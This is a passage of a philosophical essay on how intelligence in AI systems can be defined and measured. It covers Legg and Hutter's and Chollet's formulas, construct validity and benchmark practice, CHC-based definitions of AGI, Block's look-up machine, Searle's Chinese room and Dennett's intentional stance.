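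Legg has since worked on a less abstract approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, proposes testing a system on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and learning, and reporting the share of a sample of adults that the system outperforms on each. The tests still measure only what a system can do, not how it does it. But the result is a profile instead of a single number, so there is no need to decide how much memory should count compared with reasoning.

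### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the observation that developers can raise a system's score on a task without making it any better at unfamiliar tasks, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on more examples. Deep Blue, for example, was good at nothing except chess, although many people in the 1970s had thought that playing chess well required the full range of human reasoning. Chollet therefore separates skill, which is the product of learning, from intelligence, which is how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill.

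In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. The full formula also averages over the courses of training the system might go through.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Value | How much the evaluator cares about the task |
| Skill | The average score in new situations, after learning |
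| Generalisation difficulty | The share of a good solution, from 0 to 1, that is missing both from the system at the start and from the simplest program that does perfectly in training |
| Priors | The share of a good solution, from 0 to 1, that the system already contains at the start |
| Experience | The relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning, compared with the length of a good solution |

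Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By Chollet's definition, the first system is twice as intelligent as the second, even though both can now do the task equally well.

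Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible agents. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but much worse at finding the longest one, which suggests that human intelligence suits particular kinds of problem. He recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to humans. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this human bias, but they admitted they didn't know how well a human would score on their measure.

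### When the training data is secret

It is unclear how to apply Chollet's definition to an LLM. He treats a training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product, so an LLM's training data counts as experience. But a trained LLM can also learn within a conversation, for example by working out the rule behind one of Hernández-Orallo's sequences from the first few terms. If the trained LLM is the learner, whatever it absorbed in training counts as priors. Priors and experience are both in the denominator of Chollet's formula, so in either case we need to know how much of the training data was relevant to the task. The developers of the leading models disclose little about that data.

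As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model solves a new kind of puzzle perfectly after seeing a few examples. If its training had little to do with such puzzles, the generalisation difficulty might be 0.5, the priors 0.1 and the experience 0.4, for a score of 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. If its training included close copies, the priors might be 0.9 and the experience 0.05. The generalisation difficulty would also fall, perhaps to 0.05, because the model already had most of the solution, and the score would be 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. The model gives the same answers in both cases, but one score is nearly twenty times the other, and someone who can't inspect the training data can't tell which is right.

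Full disclosure would allow a rough estimate but not an exact one, because Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. The quantities also depend on the reference machine. Gurevich gives an example in which the generalisation difficulty is 1/100. If another machine adds a million bits to both program lengths, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that needed hardly any generalisation now seems to need almost the maximum.

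Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He designed the ARC puzzles to require little beyond the basic ideas about objects, numbers and space that people have from infancy. He says that AI systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, which would seem to rule out an LLM trained on much of the internet. A later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a human needs. This measures how quickly the system learns during the test, but not how much it learned beforehand.

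### Does slow learning count against a system?

Chen and colleagues argued that slow learning need not mean less intelligence, using their example of two chess masters, one of whom took ten times as long to learn. Chollet could agree that the two are equally good at chess, but he would add that one is better at learning, which is what he means by "intelligence". To that extent, they disagree about how to define the word.

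They may also disagree about what slow learning indicates. In a comment on Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi argued that LLMs need far more language than infants do, and that this gap is best explained by a difference in process, with infants recognising patterns and LLMs relying on the sheer quantity of data. David Duffy accepted the gap but doubted that it made the two processes so different. Freschi treats the gap as evidence, so her claim can be tested. If LLMs only accumulate examples, they should fail badly on problems unlike any they have seen. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 count against the strongest version of her claim, though they don't show that LLMs learn as infants do.

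Legg and Hutter fall somewhere in between. They don't think a rat with human abilities would be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller, so they leave computing resources out of their definition. But an agent that learns slowly during its test gets a lower score, because it misses rewards in the meantime. Time spent learning before the test doesn't lower its score.

Speed of learning also matters for prediction. If the rules of chess changed, the player who had learned the game faster would probably adapt better. This prediction is less certain for an LLM, because a model that needed enormous amounts of text in training may still pick up a new rule from a few examples.

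### What remains to be measured

Legg and Hutter stipulate that intelligence is success, that simple environments carry more weight, and that an agent's internal workings and history are irrelevant. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, researchers can estimate by experiment how much reward an agent earns in particular environments. Chollet stipulates that skill alone is not intelligence and lets the evaluator choose the tasks and their values. Researchers then have to measure the skill and estimate how much knowledge the system started with and how much it had to learn.

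No experiment could show which definition is correct, and Chollet says that his isn't meant to be the only valid one. A large enough table of ready-made answers could have very high universal intelligence but almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition, because it contained the solutions from the start. The two scores would not contradict each other, since they measure different things.

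## The view that a score counts only after the test is validated

People usually compare AI systems by their scores on a benchmark whose makers say it measures, for example, reasoning. Few use Legg and Hutter's formula or Chollet's. Researchers who want AI to adopt the standards of psychological testing object that a benchmark score is evidence about reasoning only after someone has shown that the benchmark measures reasoning. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare careless uses of benchmarks to LinkedIn's puzzle games, which rank players by speed and tell some of them that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The games may time players accurately, but finishing a sudoku quickly is poor evidence that someone is smarter than other people.

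Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. They have three main accounts of construct validity, and each would require different evidence for the claim "this model can reason".

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to check a test of a construct such as anxiety when no outside standard is good enough to check it against. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" (from the Greek for "lawful"; Trochim, *The Nomological Network*), a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things we can observe. The laws may be only statistical, for example that anxious people tend to sweat more when they expect to fail.

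Suppose scores on a test correlate (0.50) with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, further studies show that the scores also correlate with ratings of how tense the students seem (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

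Correlations can also set rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects its construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two quantities have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, which they define for the example as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of their variation (leaving out random error) is irrelevant to creativity. If they also correlate 0.60 with success at a puzzle that calls for creativity, a tentative minimum for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. The true share is then between 36% and 84%.

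On this view, researchers who want to show that a model can reason should first state how reasoning relates to particular tasks and to other abilities, and then check whether models' scores fit. If they don't, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Researchers may change the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl point out that this redefines the construct, so they ask for new data to support the revised theory.

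### Justified inferences

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores and not to the test, because scores also depend on who takes the test and in what setting. An interpretation can be wrong because the test leaves out important parts of the construct, or because something irrelevant affects the scores. For example, a science test that is hard to read understates what poor readers know about science. A reading test that uses a well-known passage inflates the scores of people who already know it, and contamination inflates LLM scores in the same way.

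Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a procedure, which is to spell out every inference from the answers to the final conclusion and then evaluate each one. For a reasoning benchmark, the inferences might be:

- Scoring: the marks correctly reflect which answers were right.
- Generalisation: the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
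- Extrapolation: it would also reason well outside the test.
- Decision: a law firm can therefore let it check contracts.

A benchmark might support the first two inferences and leave the others open. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this kind of approach to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim only that a system can answer such questions, researchers mainly have to check that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds in other settings. They don't have to show that the test measures reasoning.

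The demand for validation should have limits. AI's proofs of famous conjectures are excellent evidence that it can prove hard theorems, even though nobody has validated open mathematical problems as a psychological test. Validation matters more when someone uses the proofs as evidence of a broader ability.

### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler and stricter condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because temperature exists and makes mercury expand.

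A benchmark measures reasoning in LLMs only if reasoning ability is a real attribute of the models and some models score higher because they have more of it. If they score higher because they have memorised more answers, the benchmark doesn't measure reasoning, even if its scores correlate with everything they should. Evidence from inside the network might help show which is the cause.

### Freiesleben's argument for the network account

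Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits LLMs best. Freiesleben considers Borsboom's causal account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than merely behave as people who reason do. A defender of the causal account could reply that we should then stop saying that benchmarks measure reasoning in LLMs. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

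Messick and Kane avoid the question of whether reasoning exists inside the model, but Freiesleben objects that they don't say enough about what reasoning is. A nomological network defines reasoning by how it relates to other things. Such networks may also be easier to study in LLMs than in people, because researchers can run the same model on many tests, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs.

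Freiesleben suggests starting with Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of studies of how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, more than 80 according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The middle level consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a single general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, which accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities.

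To build a reasoning benchmark this way, researchers would make and validate separate tests of tasks such as continuing sequences, drawing logical conclusions and planning, and combine the results into a weighted average. They would then check that models with higher averages tend to have better working memory, as is true of people, and that the averages are unrelated to emotional intelligence.

### Can human data fix what "reasoning" means for an LLM?

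CHC theory also links reasoning to processing speed. But an LLM's speed depends partly on the chips it runs on, and on slower chips it will give the same answers more slowly. If we keep the human network, the LLM fits our idea of a good reasoner less well on slower chips, although it reasons in exactly the same way. If we remove the link to speed, we change the network and so, by Cronbach and Meehl's principle, slightly change what we mean by "reasoning".

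This problem isn't fatal, since removing one link among many may hardly change the meaning. Freiesleben accepts that CHC is a theory of human cognition and that the right network for LLMs may be different. The reason to start with the human network is that people who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well. Testing the model against that network shows whether those expectations are justified.

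The human network is useful for that purpose, but it can't settle whether a model that breaks the pattern can reason. If a model does very well on reasoning tests and very badly on working memory tests, its reasoning score may be misleading, or its abilities may be related to one another differently from ours. Freiesleben thinks we should usually suspect the benchmark first, because the methods for designing benchmarks are immature. That is sensible advice about where to look, but it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

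Cronbach and Meehl use temperature as an example. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room by entirely different methods, but they are confident that both are temperature because a well-supported theory connects them. Nobody has a comparable theory that connects reasoning in people with reasoning in LLMs. We can therefore learn from human data what we ordinarily expect of something that reasons, but not whether a model's high scores have the same source as a person's.

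Psychologists often fall short of Cronbach and Meehl's standard. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few have followed the advice to use networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A benchmark maker who borrows a test from psychology can't assume that anyone has validated it, even for people.

### How benchmark makers fall short

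In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues made an earlier version of this complaint in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Salaudeen and colleagues cite that paper for the point that overgeneralised results make evaluations less credible. Bean and colleagues have since measured how common the weaknesses are. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Using keyword searches, an LLM and human reviewers, they narrowed these down to 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for LLMs, and 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each.

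| What the makers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

However, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

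Small differences between scores can look important when they are reported without statistics. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 84 right on a different random sample of 100. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. That is about 4 percentage points for each model and 5.4 points for the difference between them. Two equally good models would differ by at least four points about half the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

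Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely.
2. Measure it and nothing else. If answers must follow a strict format, for example, test separately whether models can follow the format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task. In AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, the numbers make the arithmetic easy, so success there may not carry over to larger numbers.
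4. Acknowledge the limits of any data taken from older tests.
5. Check for contamination, and keep some questions private.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new questions and compared models over several runs, but they didn't analyse the errors. Models later did much worse on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

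The survey has weaknesses. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. And a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never showed that it was, though people who rely on its scores then have no good way of knowing.

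### A definition of AGI based on CHC theory

One response is to start from a theory of human abilities and choose tests to fit it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They chose ten broad abilities from CHC theory, excluding physical ones such as touch and movement, and made each worth up to 10 percentage points. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

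| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

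The models scored zero on memory storage because they cannot keep learning from new experiences, as a person does when remembering yesterday's conversation. Both models are now old, so these totals are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

The totals also depend on the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed CHC theory independently of AI, but that Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests and what counts as passing. Someone who thought vision, hearing and speed had little to do with intelligence could leave them out. GPT-4 would then score 24 out of 70 (34%) and GPT-5 would score 44 (63%). Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend reporting all ten scores, since a system with a total of 90% might still have no long-term memory.

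The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives some weight to how a system does a task. An LLM can answer questions about a long project if its developer puts all the records into the text it reads each time. They call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong working memory compensates for missing long-term storage. They think such workarounds make AI look more general than it is, and that this one fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

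### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues give each system a profile of results on ten faculties instead of a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

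They propose measuring the faculties in three stages. Researchers first give a system a wide range of tasks, ideally with private questions and an independent check of the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they compare the system's results with people's to draw up the profile. A system that beat the median person on nine faculties but not on the tenth would still have a significant weakness, and would probably struggle with some real tasks.

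Researchers still have to decide how to combine the tests of a single faculty, such as memory. Many of the tests didn't exist when the framework came out in March 2026, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the faculties where they thought the gaps were largest.

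### Measuring what a system accomplishes

Because Burnell and colleagues assess only what a system can accomplish, they can compare systems of very different designs, including ones whose workings are secret or poorly understood. They also test the whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They judge memory only by how well a system keeps track of information over time, so a system that did this by rereading its records could get credit that Hendrycks and colleagues would not give it.

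Burnell and colleagues' approach seems right for finding out whether a system can manage a long project for a client, because the client doesn't care where the system keeps its notes. It works less well for showing that the system has a particular faculty. They give the example of a memory test about historical events, which would measure the ability to search instead if the system could search the internet. To isolate one faculty, researchers therefore have to know something about how the system got its answers.

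Earlier writers on validity gave more importance to the processes behind people's answers. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test, and described a study showing that a US Navy aptitude test measured two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Messick thought that studying these processes possibly provided the most illuminating evidence.

### Tests validated on people may measure something else in machines

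Because validity depends on who takes the test, a test that is valid for people may not be valid for LLMs. When a psychologist reads out a list of digits and asks someone to repeat it backwards, the person has to hold the digits in mind. When a user types the same list to an LLM, the digits stay in the text the model is processing. A perfect answer is therefore weaker evidence of working memory in the model than in the person.

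Tests designed for humans can also make models look less capable than they are. LLMs usually receive text in chunks that may be whole words or parts of words, and Burnell and colleagues note that this has caused trouble with spelling. A model might therefore fail a puzzle about the letters in a word even though it could reason well about the same puzzle in another form.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 paper by Tom Sühr and colleagues, calls for replacing human tests with ones designed for AI. But new tests would need validation too, and giving up human tests would make it harder to compare machines with people. A less drastic solution is to keep the human tests that seem useful and validate them again on machines. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that human faculties may not correspond neatly to those of AI, and that researchers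 still have to find out how each faculty relates to performance in the real world. For example, researchers could check whether models' scores on a planning test predict how often the models finish long projects, and do so better than scores on a test of factual recall.

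## The view that the internal process matters

When a person and an LLM both repeat a list of digits backwards, they give the same answer but may have reached it very differently. This matters to people who validate tests because the test may not measure the same thing in both. According to the third view, how a system reaches its answers also matters to whether it is intelligent. Two systems could give the same answers to every question anyone might ask, and still only one of them might be intelligent. The best-known argument for this view is in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, who called the view "psychologism".

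### Block's look-up machine

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He argues against defining it as the capacity to give sensible replies in a conversation, whatever the other person says. This definition is harder to refute than one based on passing the Turing test, because it doesn't depend on how gullible the interrogator is.

Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. A machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine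 finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up, and a longer test would only require a longer list.

This machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without being intelligent. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who has to hear the question, the programmers did all their thinking before the conversation began.

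Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead". Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that many courses on the philosophy of AI begin with Block's conclusion. Tim Maudlin relied on a similar table when he said that performance alone could never persuade him.

Block rejects the objection that any intelligent machine gets its intelligence from its programmers. He replies that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped to produce it. He also says that the look-up machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, and that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, without programmers.

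Another objection is that Block has merely invented a new meaning for "intelligent". He answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn how he does it, we stop taking the games as evidence of his intelligence, so we already care how people produce their behaviour. But playing one grandmaster alone would presumably expose him, so the example shows only that *some* behaviour can mislead us, not that a system could behave intelligently in every possible situation without being intelligent. For that claim, Block relies on our intuition that the look-up machine isn't intelligent, which Legg and Hutter's definition contradicts.

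Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work as humans do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one kind of process, a very simple search through an enormous memory. He says such a search lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles, but admits he can't say much more. This makes it hard to apply his view to LLMs, which don't work like his machine but may not work like us either.

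### How large the table would be

LLMs read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If there are 50,000 different tokens, the number of possible sequences of 100 tokens (about 75 English words) is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store one sequence, there would be room for only one in every 10^390.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so a table would need far fewer of them. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses an estimate of about five bits of information per English word. Each extra word then multiplies the number of likely passages by about 2^5, or 32, so there are about 32^75, or 10^113, likely passages of 75 words. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

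An hour of conversation is much longer than 75 words, and Block roughly estimates that there are 10^1,500 possible hour-long conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, tried to shrink the table by limiting the interrogator to short remarks made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words. This still left about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn.

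### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Shieber agrees that Block's machine is conceivable, but argues that a conversation can show that a system is not such a machine. If 75 out of 100 darts thrown at random at a board land in a red region of unknown size, the region probably covers more than half of the board. Similarly, suppose an interrogator runs *k* randomly chosen tests and a system replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. The chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible tests is then less than e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

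Shieber assumes that the universe could store 10^200 bits, although the physics he cites puts the limit at about 10^120. Even with that much storage, a table covering half of all possible tests would not fit once the tests were about 140 words long, which is less than a minute of speech. So a system that passes enough tests of that length must be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

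Block anticipated the objection that his machine is impossible. He replied that a definition of intelligence has to be right in every conceivable case, so the machine only has to be *logically* possible. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes might fit inside a human head. Shieber answered that the physical limit on information holds however finely matter can be divided.

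We could instead change the definition to count a system as intelligent only if it can converse sensibly without an exponentially large memory. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the system. I think he is right, but Shieber's argument shows that behaviour can be evidence about whether a system meets that condition.

Block and Shieber can therefore both be right. Block's machine counts against the constitutive claim that intelligence *is* the capacity for sensible conversation. It only slightly weakens the evidential claim that sensible conversation is a good sign of intelligence, because we could never encounter such a machine. Shieber doesn't claim to have proved that whatever passes the Turing test is intelligent, because an unintelligent process other than Block's machine might pass it.

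McDermott doubts that the table would be unintelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating results in advance and storing them. Suppose someone used an automatic procedure to turn an intelligent computer model of a mind into a table. McDermott argues that if we attribute mental states to the original program, we should attribute them to the faster version too. But a printed table of logarithms doesn't calculate anything, even though somebody calculated every number in it. Storing the results of thinking may likewise just mean that the thinking happened earlier, which is what Block said about his programmers.

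### What an LLM could have stored

LLMs are far too small to be Block's machine. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. Even with only one bit per entry, a table of that size could not cover all the likely English passages of more than about nine words, since 32 likely choices for each word give 32^9, or about 3.5 × 10^13, passages of nine words.

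But two terabytes could hold the text of about four million books of 500,000 characters each, though a real network also needs its parameters for other things. Shieber's argument works only if the interrogator can ask about anything. A table with 1,000 entries is enough to pass a benchmark with 1,000 published questions, so an LLM could pass it from memory even though it could never memorise every conversation.

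A table also has no answer to a question that isn't in it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12. If a model answers many questions that weren't in its training data, it must be doing more than retrieving whole answers. It might still be combining memorised pieces using crude rules of thumb, so we can rule out a table without knowing what the process is.

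The same network can also memorise and reason at different times. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a network that first memorised sums, then learned a general method and finally lost what it had memorised. They add that whether memorisation counts against a model depends on what we are asking about. A model that has memorised a fact carries that information, but may not be able to reason with it.

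### Searle's Chinese room

People often confuse Block's argument with one that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules for matching and copying symbols to produce answers that read like those of a native speaker. The person follows the program perfectly but still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

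Block objects only to programs that are too simple. He thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, whereas Searle thinks no program, however sophisticated, could make a system understand. If Block is right, researchers could learn something about whether an LLM is intelligent by finding out what it computes. They couldn't if Searle is right, because an LLM is a program.

The usual reply to Searle is that the person is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do everything in their head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that this person would be running a second system that does understand it. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this. Searle does give an argument, so Shieber is too harsh in calling his position an article of faith, but the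 argument depends on an intuition about a program far too large for anyone to picture in detail.

### Three kinds of understanding

Block never explained what "richness" was. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more specific, although they write about understanding rather than intelligence. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then describe three kinds of understanding, each requiring a different kind of internal organisation.

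| Kind of understanding | What the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A "feature", which is an internal representation that connects the many ways in which a thing can appear | One feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
| State-of-the-world | Connections between features that match the facts, or a record that changes as the facts change | A link between the bridge and San Francisco, or a record of the pieces on a game board |
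| Principled | A "circuit", which is a part of the network that works out the answers to a whole class of problems | A general method for adding hours on a clock |

Conceptual understanding requires more than a feature that becomes active whenever the bridge comes up. The feature might represent famous landmarks in general, so researchers have to check that it responds most strongly to this bridge. The feature must also affect what the model writes, which they can test by changing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

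State-of-the-world understanding requires knowing facts about a thing that aren't part of what it is. Being a mammal is part of being a cat, but the Golden Gate Bridge could have been in another city, so a model has to learn that it is in San Francisco. Principled understanding goes further, because a model that has it no longer needs to store each case separately. For example, a model that has learned a method for adding can work out sums that aren't on any list it has memorized.

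Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, a principle learned in training, from the "fluid" ability to work out a new principle for a new kind of problem. They thought that LLMs were weaker at the fluid ability, but that judgement now looks dated, given the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that LLMs understand everything they answer correctly, because an LLM uses many mechanisms at once, including memorised text, unreliable shortcuts and general methods. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. Even a model with a sound method for judging logical arguments may reject a valid argument because its premises seem absurd. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at overriding them and at looking for a few principles that explain many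 facts. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a model understands a particular task than whether it understands in general.

Their account is a clear improvement on "richness", because it specifies what researchers should look for. But it may be too generous. A pocket calculator has a compact circuit that adds correctly in cases nobody has listed, and few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the neural network learned its method from examples, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. That would make understanding depend partly on a system's history, which Block thought irrelevant in the case of his machine. They could instead require a broad network of concepts as well as a circuit. This seems more promising, but then a small neural network that can only add wouldn't understand addition either, although they use one as their main example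 of principled understanding.

### "It is just predicting text"

Many people think they know enough about the process inside LLMs to dismiss LLMs, because developers train them to predict the next token. Hussain and colleagues discuss this argument as "Justaism", after claims that LLMs are "just" one thing or another. The argument assumes that a simple training objective can only produce a simple system. Their counterexample is evolution, which in a sense selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants. The same reasoning would make humans "just next-child producers", yet evolution produced brains that can do physics.

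Hussain and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, because our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of text. But people with goals and beliefs wrote most of that text, so a model might predict it better by learning to represent those goals. Some prominent theories also hold that the human brain works largely by prediction. If prediction were too simple to produce thought, those theories would imply that humans don't think either. Describing a model as a text predictor is also incomplete, because it leaves out post-training.

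A second version is that an LLM is "just a machine". If thinking is defined as something only humans can do, this is true but uninformative. Biologists found it useful to extend words such as "emotion" to other animals once the evidence supported it, and Hussain and colleagues see no reason in principle to treat machines differently. A third version is that LLMs just memorise. Hussain and colleagues reply that people who say this often don't show how much a model relies on memory, or explain why relying on memory rules out thinking, even though humans also use memory in tasks that seem to require reasoning.

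None of this shows that LLMs think, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim it does. They criticize people who say "just" without naming the missing ability. They exempt critics who identify a specific weakness or, like Searle, give a substantive theoretical argument.

If the internal process matters, saying that an LLM is not intelligent is a claim about what happens inside it, so a confident denial needs evidence from inside the network just as much as a confident attribution does. Searle's argument is an exception, because if it works, it applies to every program.

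## The view that there is no observer-independent quantity to measure

Most people who argue about whether an LLM is intelligent or has goals assume there is a fact to discover. Some philosophers doubt this for agency, because they think whether a system has goals depends partly on how someone interprets it. Critics of intelligence testing have made a different claim, that "general intelligence" doesn't name a single quantity. The two claims are independent, since a system could have definite goals even if there were no single scale of intelligence.

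### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which is how a cook can predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

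| System | Prediction from the intentional stance | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that it is at 18°C, so it will turn on the boiler. | Easy, because anyone can learn how the switch works. |
| Chess program | It wants to win and knows that taking the knight would cost it a rook, so it will leave the knight alone. | Possible, but someone would have to trace an enormous number of steps. |
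| LLM agent organising a party | It wants guests to come, so it will invite people before the day. | Someone would have to calculate the network's output word by word. |

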